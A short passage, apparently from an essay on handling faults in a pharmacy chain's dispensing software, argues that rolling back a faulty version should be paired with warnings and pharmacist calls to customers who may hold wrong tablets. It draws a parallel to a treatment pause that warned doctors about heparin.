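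The announcement of the pause also warned doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients, a benefit the cost formula omits. A rollback needs a warning too, because it stops new errors but does nothing about the wrong tablets already in people's homes. When the chain confirms a fault, it should search its records for every order the faulty version could have affected and have a pharmacist phone those customers, starting with those who take the most dangerous drugs.
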